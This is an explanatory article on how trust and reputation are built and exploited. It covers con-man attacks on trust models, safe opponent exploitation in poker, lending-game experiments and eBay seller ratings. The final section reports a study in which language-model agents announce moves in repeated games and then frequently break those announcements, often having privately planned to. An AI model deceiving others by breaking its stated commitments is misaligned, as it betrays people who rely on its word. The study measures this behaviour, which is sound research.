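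*Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010) proves that, with the right cycle length, a con man can indefinitely repeat a cycle of good acts followed by one betrayal against REGRET, FIRE, an early model by Yu and Singh, and probabilistic models such as the beta system and TRAVOS. To return to a beta score of *T* before each betrayal, the con man needs *T*/(1 − *T*) good acts per cycle, which is one for a score of 0.5, four for 0.8 and nineteen for 0.95. The con man needs to know the settings of FIRE and of Yu and Singh's model, but not those of REGRET or a beta system.

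Salehi-Abari and White count an attack as successful if the victim's score for the con man stays high, whether or not the attack is profitable. In the buyer-seller game, a seller that honours four deals and then betrays the buyer earns an average of 1.2 per deal. It would earn the same by announcing that it honours 80% of its deals at random. A score of 0.8 is accurate for this seller, but the buyer is wrong to assume that the next deal carries the average risk. The buyer loses the most from this mistake if the seller saves its betrayals for the largest deals.

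Forgetting makes the cycle of honouring and betraying longer but doesn't necessarily stop it. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a seller that alternates between honouring and betraying loses the buyer after its first betrayal. If it honours two deals before each betrayal, it keeps the buyer forever and earns an average of about 1.33 per deal. A factor of 0.5 would stop the cycle, but the buyer would also leave an honest seller after one damaged parcel.

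Another approach is to make trust harder to rebuild after each betrayal. In Yu and Singh's early model, trust runs from −1 to 1. With one of the settings that Salehi-Abari and White tested, each good act closes 10% of the gap between current trust and 1. When trust is high, a betrayal widens the gap by a quarter, so a con man at 0.8 falls to 0.75 and needs three good acts to recover. Three good acts are also enough after every later betrayal, so trust gets no harder to rebuild.

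After each betrayal, Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, reduces the rate at which good acts build trust and increases the rate at which betrayals reduce it. With the same starting rates and their setting for how fast the penalty grows, the con man needs about 4 good acts to regain the lost trust after the first betrayal, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four. They prove that this number keeps rising, so no fixed cycle length can exploit AER forever. A con man who keeps lengthening the cycle can still betray, but less and less often.

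An honest seller who makes occasional mistakes faces the same rising penalty, because AER treats accidents and betrayals alike. After five damaged parcels, the seller too would need 66 good deals to recover. The 2009 version lets the rate of trust-building recover slowly with good behaviour, but after 400 rounds against a con man who betrayed once in 21 rounds, that rate had fallen from 5% of the gap to about 0.005%. Salehi-Abari and White's simulations paired the trust model only with con men, so they don't measure how much this severity would harm honest sellers.

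In *TrustGuard* (2005), Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu tried to punish bad behaviour severely while tolerating honest errors. They average the ratings within each period, so one accident among many deals has little effect. They then combine the current average, the past average and the change between them, giving a fall more weight than a rise. Suppose the two averages get a weight of 0.5 each, a rise gets 0.1 and a fall gets 0.8. A seller whose average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 then has a trust value of 0.74, while one whose average falls from 0.9 to 0.5 has a value of 0.38. An honest seller who has one equally bad period loses just as much trust, so the weights have to balance quick detection against fairness.

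### Trust models inside learning agents

These systems produce a score but mostly don't specify how an agent should act on it. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) builds trust models into agents that learn from rewards which actions work best. Each agent estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate and uses that estimate when valuing each action. The agents played 25-round games against 47 scripted strategies. One of these, Prober, defects in the first round and cooperates in the next two. If the other player cooperated in rounds two and three, Prober then defects for the rest of the game.

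An agent that relied only on its own experience averaged 61.4 points per game, where full cooperation would have earned 75. Two agents that used reports from others, one in the style of TRAVOS, both averaged 63.3, but the 1.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. Against opponents that probe for weakness, these two averaged 50.4 and the agent without reports averaged 33.2. This suggests that warnings help most when an agent would lose many points by learning from experience, although Babashov and Gini didn't test the difference against these opponents separately.

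The study had no learning agent without a trust model, so it can't show whether trust models helped. Its payoffs also differ from the standard prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, while mutual defection gives each player −1, so an agent that correctly expects defection still does better by cooperating. Babashov and Gini warn that total points are a poor measure of cooperation, because an agent can raise its score by building trust and then defecting in the last round.

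## Can a poker program act on its model of an opponent without being misled by it?

A poker program that predicts an opponent from past hands works from an incomplete record, because nobody has to show their cards after the other player folds. The program often never learns whether a bet was a bluff, whereas a buyer in an online market usually finds out eventually whether the seller cheated. The opponent's own play also partly determines which cards are missing from the record.

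The poker programs that have beaten top professionals avoid the problem by playing close to an equilibrium. Murgoci and colleagues point out that these programs treat each hand separately, ignoring what the opponent did in earlier ones. An opponent therefore has nothing to manipulate, but the programs also win less from weak players than they could. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) judges that attempts to do better have so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

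### What a fold hides

In a simple example, the opponent can make one last bet of 1 chip into a pot of 1 chip. The opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and the program's hand is in between. If the opponent checks (declines to bet), both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If the opponent bets, the program can fold and give up the pot, or call. Calling wins 2 chips (the pot and the bet) if the opponent is bluffing with a weak hand, and loses 1 if the opponent's hand is strong. When a share *x* of bets are bluffs, calling earns 2*x* − (1 − *x*) = 3*x* − 1 chips on average, so calling is better than folding only if more than 1/3 of bets are bluffs.

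Suppose the program starts by calling half of all bets, and the first 20 hands it sees by calling are all strong. A beta score then estimates the probability of a bluff as (0 + 1)/(0 + 20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 0.05. This is far below 1/3, so the program folds to every bet from then on. The opponent can now bluff with all its weak hands, and the estimate stays at 1/22 because the program folds and never sees those hands. If the program could see the cards, ten bluffs in a row would raise the estimate above 1/3.

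When a poker program folds, it doesn't find out whether its opponent was bluffing, and a bluffer wins the pot. A buyer who stops trusting a seller also stops collecting evidence, but the seller earns nothing from that buyer in the meantime.

How often the opponent bets can still reveal that it is bluffing. About half of all hands are strong, so an opponent who bets only strong hands has about a one in a thousand chance of betting ten times in a row. If the opponent bets a share *f* of its hands, at least 1 − 1/(2*f*) of those bets must be bluffs. If it bets 80% of the time, at least 37.5% of its bets are bluffs, and the program should call even if it has never seen one.

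A careful opponent can get around this test by betting all its weak hands but only half its strong ones. It then bets 75% of the time, and from that rate alone the program can conclude only that at least 1/3 of the bets are bluffs, although the true share is 2/3. The opponent loses nothing by checking a strong hand while the program folds to every bet, because it wins the pot either way. To detect this strategy, the program would have to combine the betting rate with the hands it sees after checks. The opponent would check and show a strong hand in a quarter of all deals, so the program could work out that strong hands account for only a third of the bets.

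Real poker has far more situations and kinds of hand, and a program that works from betting frequencies has to guess which hands the opponent held. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) guess that the opponent plays as close to equilibrium as its betting allows. If an equilibrium player would raise 50% of the time in some position and the opponent raises only 30%, their program assumes that the opponent raises with its best 30% of hands. This is sensible against an ordinary cautious player, but a deceiver could raise just as rarely with its worst hands.

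### Why the best reply is risky

The table shows what the program earns per hand, on average, in the one-bet game. All three opponents bet every strong hand.

| Program's reply to a bet | Opponent never bluffs | Opponent bluffs with half its weak hands | Opponent bluffs with every weak hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Call half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always call | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

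The game is in equilibrium when the program calls half the time and the opponent bluffs with half of its weak hands. The program's equilibrium payoff, 0.25, is the *value* of the game to it. A strategy's *exploitability* is how far below that value an ideal opponent could push the program's payoff. Calling half the time has an exploitability of zero. Against an opponent who never bluffs, always folding is the best reply and doubles the program's payoff. But its exploitability is 0.25, because an opponent who bluffs with every weak hand would reduce the program's payoff to zero.

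The best reply is as extreme when the evidence is weak as when it is strong. If the program treats its estimate of the share of bluffs as exact, it should always fold, whether that estimate is 0.05 or 0.32.

An opponent can therefore pretend to be timid until the program starts folding, then bluff. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the *get-taught-and-exploited* problem. In this game, while the program calls half the time, the opponent earns an average of 0.75 per hand whether it bluffs or not, so pretending to be timid doesn't reduce its winnings.

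A program can also be misled by gaps in its own data. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program played two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It followed a near-equilibrium strategy for 1,000 hands while it counted the opponent's actions, then switched to the best response to its model of the opponent, which it updated every 50 hands. It beat three weak programs from past competitions by 27% to 91% more than a near-equilibrium player did. But against an opponent that always raised, its win rate fell for several hundred hands after the switch. In hand 1,006, it raised with a very weak hand because its model predicted a fold. The program had little data on how this opponent responded to a long series of raises, so the model used an equilibrium player's response instead.

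Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest exploiting an opponent only while the program's win rate is high. This would help against stronger players, but a patient deceiver could lose for a while first so that the program starts exploiting.

### Models that allow for hidden cards

A Bayesian opponent model assigns a probability to every strategy the opponent might be using and updates those probabilities after each hand. The usual starting point is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution to more than two actions. Using it amounts to counting how often the opponent takes each action with each set of cards it could hold. The program can update the right count if the opponent shows its cards, but not if the hand ends in a fold.

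Ganzfried and Sun study a small game in which the opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability and makes a big or a small bet, while the program always holds a queen. To keep the problem simple, they assume the program never sees the opponent's card. Suppose the program starts with one imaginary big bet and one imaginary small bet for each card, so it expects a big bet half the time with either card. If it saw a big bet with a king, its estimate for kings would rise to 2/3 and its estimate for jacks would stay at 1/2. When the card stays hidden, a big bet is equally likely to have come from either card, so both estimates rise to 7/12.

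The two estimates then stay equal however many hidden bets follow. The program learns how often the opponent bets big, but never which card the opponent holds when doing so, unless its starting assumptions favour one answer. Earlier methods approximated these calculations by random sampling, while Ganzfried and Sun give an exact method for a class of games.

This accounts for missing evidence but doesn't prevent deception. The model still assumes the opponent has one fixed strategy, and the best reply to its average prediction can be as exploitable as any other best reply. Ganzfried and Sun therefore recommend combining the model with a more cautious reply.

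### Restricted Nash responses

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed capping the program's possible loss. The program chooses the strategy that earns the most against its model, considering only strategies whose exploitability is at most ε. The calculation was too slow for all but very simple games, and they applied it only to rock-paper-scissors.

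*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a practical way to compute such strategies. It modifies the game so that, in each hand, the opponent must follow the program's model with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. The program doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces. Its equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*, which ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 to the best reply to the model when *p* is 1.

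No strategy that is equally or less exploitable earns more against the model than the restricted response does. Such a strategy would earn more in the modified game when the opponent followed the model and would risk no more when the opponent was free to play anything, so the restricted response would not have been the program's best choice.

Such a compromise gains little in the one-bet game. A program that calls 40% of bets earns 0.30 against an opponent who never bluffs but only 0.20 against one who always does, so it risks exactly as much as it gains. Compromise works better in larger games, where some departures from equilibrium win a lot from one opponent and are hard for others to punish. In one case in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), setting *p* to 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best reply with only 6% of its exploitability.

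Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in two-player Texas hold'em. One opponent, A60, was so weak that a good counter-strategy won much more from it than from a player who folds every hand. The table gives winnings per hand in thousandths of a small bet, the fixed bet in the first two betting rounds. The average covers eight opponents, including A60.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average | Worst result |
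|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response gave up almost three quarters of the winnings from A60 but avoided the large losses to everyone else. These opponents were other programs that weren't designed to deceive it. A deceiver who knew the restricted response could win more than 45, though not much more than about 100, the exploitability that Johanson and colleagues aimed for when they chose *p*. The researchers also had plenty of data, typically 5 million hands per model, with the opponent's cards visible.

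A model of an opponent is usually more accurate in some situations than in others. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) therefore lets *p* vary between decisions, so that the program relies on the model most where it has the most data. In games too large to solve in full, programs look only a few moves ahead. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) extends restricted responses so that the program can also exploit mistakes the opponent will make after those moves. This more than doubled the program's winnings against opponents with such weaknesses, but the program was given a model of the opponent and didn't have to learn one.

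Ganzfried and Sun consider it too pessimistic to assume that an opponent who departs from the model will play perfectly against the program. They show that if the opponent's true probabilities differ only slightly from the model's, the program's payoff also changes only slightly. This protects the program from small estimation errors, but not from an opponent who switches from never bluffing to always bluffing, as a deceiver would.

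### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits the loss per hand but still allows one. In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded that no program could depart from equilibrium and still guarantee the value of the game, even if it gambled only with past winnings. Suppose a program is $50 ahead after 50 rounds of a game whose value is zero, and then plays 50 more rounds with a strategy that can lose at most $1 per round. The opponent may have been playing an equilibrium all along, in which case the $50 was luck. The program would then be risking a loss because it had been dealt good cards, and over many such matches it could average less than the value of the game.

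Their later work, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), reversed this conclusion. According to Milec and colleagues, it shows that a program can safely improve its payoff by tracking how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes, excluding gains from lucky cards, and risking at most that amount.

In the one-bet game, checking a strong hand is such a mistake. Against a program that calls half the time, an opponent with a strong hand wins 1.5 on average by betting but only 1 by checking, so the program gains 0.5 in expectation each time the opponent checks and shows a strong hand. The program can then always fold for two hands, risking 0.25 in each. Even if the opponent bluffs at every chance in those hands, the program's expected total is no lower than if it had played the equilibrium throughout.

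This makes the get-taught-and-exploited attack unprofitable, because the opponent has to give something away before the program will leave its equilibrium strategy, and it can't expect to win back more than it gave.

It also rules out many tempting exploits. An opponent loses nothing by never bluffing against a program that calls half the time, so the program earns no allowance from seeing 20 strong hands in a row and has to keep calling at the same rate. Hidden cards make the accounting stricter, because when several hands could explain a bet, the program has to assume the one with which the opponent gave away the least.

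Safe exploitation is therefore possible in two-player zero-sum games where the opponent has a strategy that loses value against an equilibrium strategy. Poker is one such game, since a player can fold the best possible hand. Rock-paper-scissors has no such losing strategy, because every move earns zero on average against a player who chooses each of the three equally often. Even an opponent who has played rock a thousand times has given that player no expected gain to risk on exploitation.

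The method also needs an equilibrium to measure mistakes against. Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) extends it to approximate equilibria, noting that earlier successes were in small games with known equilibria. In games that aren't zero-sum, including the trust game, an equilibrium strategy doesn't give the same protection against every opponent. For such games, Damer and Gini propose weighing the program's confidence in its prediction against the maximum acceptable loss.

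### Programs from 2026

Three recent programs play Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for a computer to solve exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, April 2026) describes a poker program built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. The program keeps running totals of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations. In the first phase of training, it plays an equilibrium strategy while learning to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, it learns to depart further from equilibrium against more exploitable training opponents, aiming for the full best reply against the weakest.

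Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer on twelve new opponents with fixed strategies, covering six playing styles in a mild and a strong form. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds (a standard betting unit) per hand more than equilibrium play did. About two thirds of the total gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and the average gain against the other eleven was about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve. The largest shortfall, 0.171, came against the mild version of a player who calls too often, probably because StratFormer tried to bluff too much. Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change strategy during a match to future work.

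AlphaExploitem, the program from Murgoci and colleagues (May 2026), reads a full record of earlier hands instead of totals. One part of its network summarises each hand, including any cards the opponent showed, and another looks for patterns across the summaries. It trained against strong and weak past versions of itself as well as hand-written weak players. In Leduc it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the same program, these figures fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half its winnings depended on knowing the opponent's past. (Different opponents make these results impossible to compare with StratFormer's.)

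None of AlphaExploitem's test opponents was designed to deceive it. One, in an even smaller game called Kuhn poker, switched between reckless betting and constant folding every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem had learned about it. Some of the past versions used in training could adapt to their opponent, which may have made AlphaExploitem somewhat more cautious, but the tests don't measure this.

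Both programs were tested for safety against an equilibrium player. StratFormer lost 0.050 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even. An equilibrium player doesn't try to punish mistakes, so these matches are weak evidence of how either program would fare against a deceiver. In the one-bet game, for example, a program that always folds earns the full 0.25 against an equilibrium opponent, but a deceiver could take all of it.

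Li and Huang (July 2026) did test their program against deceivers. Their method, *confidence-scheduled restricted responses*, adds two checks to a restricted Nash response. The program counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations and compares each frequency with its equilibrium level. It treats a difference as real only when a strict statistical test supports it, and then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. From this model it calculates restricted responses with increasing values of *p*. Before playing a response, the program calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount is more than 0.15 chips per hand.

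This limit holds even if the model is completely wrong, because the last calculation doesn't use the model. But it is a weaker guarantee than safe exploitation, because the program can take the risk without first gaining anything from the opponent's mistakes. Over 800 hands, it could therefore in principle lose 120 chips more than an equilibrium player would.

Actual losses were much smaller. One deceptive opponent played badly in an obvious way until the program began to exploit it, then switched to the best reply to the program's new strategy. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without the limit. Another opponent always knew the program's strategy and played the best reply in every hand. The program's expected loss in the worst hand was 0.063 chips, while without the limit it lost an average of 1.79 per hand.

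Caution also reduced the winnings. Against 24 opponents with fixed strategies, the program eventually gained 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew each opponent's strategy exactly. It had most trouble with the twelve opponents who made many small errors instead of one or two large ones. It had found enough evidence to act against only one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400, and seven after 5,000. Calculating the worst case exactly is also feasible only in small games. Working out each candidate strategy took 7 seconds in standard Leduc, which has three card ranks, and about 35 seconds in a version with five.

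## Do people and online sellers exploit trust as the theory predicts?

Towards the end of a reputation game, the equilibrium requires a strategic player to randomise with the exact probabilities that keep the other side indifferent between its options. People playing for small sums in a laboratory probably won't calculate those probabilities, though a computer can. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested how closely people's play matches the equilibrium.

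### A lending game in the laboratory

In their game, one borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows how the earlier rounds ended and decides whether to lend. A borrower who gets a loan either repays it or defaults. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but the experimenters set the payoffs so that a few earn more by repaying. Everyone knows how common these honest borrowers are, but only the borrower knows whether he or she is one.

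Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, later reanalysed the data. He gives these payoffs, in a laboratory currency, for the sessions with 33% honest borrowers:

| What happens in the round | Lender's payoff | Ordinary borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 |

A lender has to be about 79% sure of repayment before lending is better than taking the certain 10. Working back from the last lender, as in the chain-store game, gives the equilibrium below. It applies as long as every earlier lender has lent and the borrower has always repaid. The last two columns show how the equilibrium changes if lenders start out slightly more trusting.

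| Round | Chance of a loan | Chance that an ordinary borrower repays | Chance of a loan, more trusting lenders | Chance of repayment, more trusting lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

Each group played the eight-round game dozens of times, and with practice its play came to roughly resemble the equilibrium. Ordinary borrowers repaid in the early rounds, then defaulted more often in nearly every successive round as the end approached. So people do build up trust and then betray it, but borrowers kept repaying for longer, and more often, than the theory predicts. Lenders also occasionally lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which no lender does in equilibrium.

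Camerer and Weigelt proposed that lenders suspected some ordinary borrowers would behave honestly anyway, a belief they called a *homemade prior* because the lenders brought it with them. To estimate it, they found the first round with a substantial number of defaults, then calculated what lenders would have to believe for an equilibrium borrower to start randomising in that round at the observed rate. The estimate was about 17%, both in the sessions with 33% honest borrowers and in others with 10%. If 17% of ordinary borrowers act honestly, a lender's starting belief that a borrower will act honestly rises from 0.33 to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67, or about 0.44. The last two columns of the table use this belief, and the first defaults there move from round 4 to round 5.

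They then ran sessions with no honest borrowers. If everyone were sure that every borrower preferred to default, backward induction would rule out any lending. The lenders in these sessions did not know that the experiment had ever included honest borrowers, yet a homemade prior of roughly 17% again fitted best.

Schmidt's estimates of the homemade prior were less stable, ranging from 7% to 55% across the eight sessions. The two sessions without honest borrowers gave 19% and 55%. Camerer and Weigelt's estimate relied on a single round of each game, so Schmidt instead fitted the model to all rounds of the games in the last two thirds of each session, allowing for random errors. A stable figure would be more useful, because a theorist could add it to the known share of honest players and predict behaviour in a new game.

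The equilibrium model clearly needs a homemade prior. Without one, it fitted the sessions with no honest borrowers worse than a model that treats every decision as a coin toss. Schmidt also tried a model in which each kind of player randomises at a fixed rate and ignores the past. It fitted much worse than the models with a homemade prior, so the players were responding to reputations. But the size of the prior needed depended on which people took part, so Schmidt calls the theory descriptive rather than predictive.

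### Making betrayal less tempting

A model with an adjustable prior can fit many patterns after the fact, so a better test is to change the payoffs and see whether behaviour moves in the predicted direction. Neral and Ochs (1992) did this in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. They ran one version of the lending game with Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and another in which an ordinary borrower earned less by defaulting.

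Oddly, the theory predicts that if default paid less, lenders would lend less often in the late rounds, even though the borrower would be less tempted to cheat. In those rounds, lenders must lend just often enough to leave the borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. With the original payoffs, repaying earns the borrower 90 less now than defaulting (150 − 60), and getting the next loan is worth 140 more than being refused (150 − 10). The lender therefore lends with probability 90/140, or 0.64. If default paid only 100, the two figures would be 40 and 90, and the probability would fall to 0.44. The borrower's chances of repaying shouldn't change, because they depend only on the lenders' payoffs.

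Both predictions failed. Neral and Ochs found a systematic response to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. That is what one would expect if people assumed that a less tempted borrower was safer, which is sensible but not part of the equilibrium calculation. A homemade prior of Camerer and Weigelt's kind can't reconcile the theory with these results, since beliefs about how many people are honest would have to jump when the payoffs changed. Schmidt's estimate of that prior jumps from 6% with the original payoffs to 30% with the lower reward for default.

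The two experiments differ in other ways. Neral and Ochs's game had six rounds, the same lender played in all of them, and the experimenters repaid every loan on behalf of honest borrowers. Schmidt warns that any of these differences could have changed how people played. They make it hard to compare the results with those of the 1988 sessions, but they don't affect the comparison between Neral and Ochs's own two sets of payoffs.

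Whether an opponent returns may matter more than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, a player with a reputation to protect faces the same behaviour from one long-lived opponent as from a series of short-lived ones. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* tested this with laboratory chain-store and buyer-seller games and found that long-lived opponents challenged the reputation significantly more. Players who were building reputations were more predictable than equilibrium randomising requires, so their past behaviour was more informative. A long-lived opponent can use what a challenge reveals in later rounds, whereas a short-lived opponent takes the risk of challenging and only later opponents can use the information.

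Results are similar in other games. Schmidt describes a chain-store experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin in which monopolists built reputations for toughness even when the experimenters had made none of them strong. Players persistently departed from the equilibrium in ways that homemade priors don't explain. Averages may also hide differences between people. In 1996, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross found that only about a quarter of their subjects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma played in a way consistent with reputation building.

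### When a reputation should do harm

In Ely and Välimäki's example of the honest mechanic, the mechanic's concern for his reputation destroys trade. *When is Reputation Bad?* traces the problem to games where customers can stay away and where anything that would attract them might also look like the work of a bad type. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) tested the effect of reputation in the laboratory. They had a long-lived player play with short-lived ones and varied whether the short-lived players could see the long-lived player's past actions. A visible record was expected to help the long-lived player in some situations and hurt in others.

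A visible record seldom did harm, but it helped less than the theory suggests in cases where it should have helped. When protecting their reputation meant treating the current partner badly, people usually put the partner first. In the mechanic example, they would replace an engine that needed replacing, regardless of what later customers might think.

On balance, the laboratory evidence suggests that people are more honest than the equilibrium predicts, but this may be partly an effect of the laboratory. In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List compared how traders from a well-functioning market behaved in a controlled experiment and in their ordinary dealings. They showed concern for others in the experiment, but in the market their behaviour was close to what self-interest predicts. An experimenter can fix the payoffs and the share of honest types, and then calculate exactly what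 a strategic player should do, but market evidence is needed to find out what real sellers do with a reputation that took years to earn.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

A reputation is only worth building if buyers pay for it. By the mid-2000s at least fifteen studies had tried to measure how much eBay buyers pay for a good reputation, mostly by comparing sellers with different ratings. Most found some benefit from positive ratings, but the sellers also differed in ways that researchers can't easily measure. A seller with hundreds of good ratings has probably also learnt to write better listings, answer questions quickly and find better stock.

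Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided the problem by having one person act as all the sellers. John Swanson, a co-author and established dealer in vintage postcards, had positive ratings from more than 2,000 buyers and one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings. Over twelve weeks he paired similar lots and sold one from each pair under his own name and the other through a new account, assigning them at random and giving buyers the same service.

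Across 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1% to 19%, though a one-sided test just reaches the usual standard of significance. The discount for being unknown is in effect a mild form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick's theory requires of newcomers.

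Whether 8% is enough to keep a seller honest depends on how much cheating brings in. A seller who takes payment, ships nothing and sells the same postcards again gains one full price if the buyer can't recover the money, which is as much as the 8.1% premium brings in on about twelve honest sales. Someone who expects to sell dozens of lots a week for years has good reason to protect that premium, but someone who plans to stop next week has almost none. The experiment measured only what buyers pay for a reputation, and the dealer never used his to cheat them.

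In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings, by buying their lots through fictitious accounts and complaining that the goods were not as described. They expected the ratings to hurt, because a complaint is strong evidence about a seller with a short record. In 1999 data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales by those with a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for those who already had one such rating.

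Yet buyers in the experiment paid no less to the accounts with complaints. The experiment had only 35 pairs of lots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Buyers may also have overlooked the complaints, because eBay's listing page at the time showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. A complaint lowered a score of 12 to 11, and buyers had to click through to learn why. Many may therefore have judged sellers by the score alone, which is a cruder trust model than the full record allowed.

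### Sellers on the way out

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction to bad news. A seller's weekly sales grew by an average of 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by an average of 8% after it. Further negative ratings had far less impact.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the postcard experiment. Swanson's service stayed the same after the planted complaints, but a real seller's first complaint may arrive just as the service is getting worse, and worse service would reduce sales by itself. In addition, Cabral and Hortacsu tracked how much a seller sold, while the experiment compared what buyers would pay for similar lots. What eBay displayed also seems to have mattered. According to Resnick and colleagues, the 2004 version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after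 eBay began showing that percentage in 2003.

After a seller's first negative rating, the next ones arrived 25% faster. Reputation theory could explain this, but so could a supplier who started sending poor stock, or buyers who complain more readily once somebody else has. In the theory, a seller with a spotless record tries hard because one bad deal would do a lot of damage. Once the record is damaged, another complaint does little further harm, so the seller makes less effort.

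The earlier version, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2004), also reports evidence that some sellers first collected favourable ratings as buyers, by paying promptly, and only then began to sell. This worked because eBay combined the ratings a person received as a buyer and as a seller. Such ratings are genuine, but they show that the person pays for goods, not that they ship them. The model in that version suggests that better sellers gain more from building a record this way, so the practice isn't in itself a sign of planned fraud.

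The finding closest to trust exploitation is that sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average just before they disappeared. The theory predicts this of a seller who has already decided to quit.

A failing business would produce much the same record. An owner who is ill or short of cash ships late, collects complaints, loses customers and closes, without planning to cheat anyone. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers were more likely to leave the lower their reputation was. This seems to fit a failing business better, since a seller planning to exploit its reputation would do best to leave while it was still high. But a final burst of fraud would also lower the reputation before the account closed, so it matters whether the reputation fell before or after the fraud began, which is hard to establish when complaints arrive late. It would help to know, for instance,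 whether the seller's last orders were going out late or not at all, and whether it was listing unusually expensive goods that it didn't own.

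## Do language-model agents break their word without being told to?

Market records rarely show whether a seller planned to cheat. Researchers can ask a language-model agent for its plan before it acts, although the written answer may not be what drives the action. *When Agents Lie* (July 2026) uses this approach in repeated games where agents announce their moves before making them. The announcements are *cheap talk*, meaning they have no direct effect on payoffs and are not binding. Five agents play ten rounds, and each round has four steps.

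1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others' announcements.
2. The agents announce their moves in turn, and each sees the announcements that came before its own.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chooses its actual move.
4. The agents learn what everybody did and earned. Each gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, and sees its own scores and comments again when it plans the next round.

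The researchers told the agents to maximise their payoffs and never told them to lie. But they asked each agent what it planned to do and, separately, what it would announce, and they stressed that the plan was private. This may have hinted that the two could differ. They didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be.

The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. It covered 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 trials of each, or about 126,000 moves. In 18 of the combinations, all five agents ran on the same model. For those groups, the table gives the percentage of moves that went against what the agent had announced and, in brackets, the percentage of these breaches where the agent's private plan had already differed from the announcement.

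| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, when all share the bill equally | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | Going out, which is fun only if fewer than half go, or staying home | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 0 to 5 fish from a lake that collapses if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
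| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer, when all suffer if nobody does | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods | 0 to 5 tokens for a pool that grows by half and benefits all equally | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link | 0 to 5 units of costly effort, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 | 25.0 (75) |

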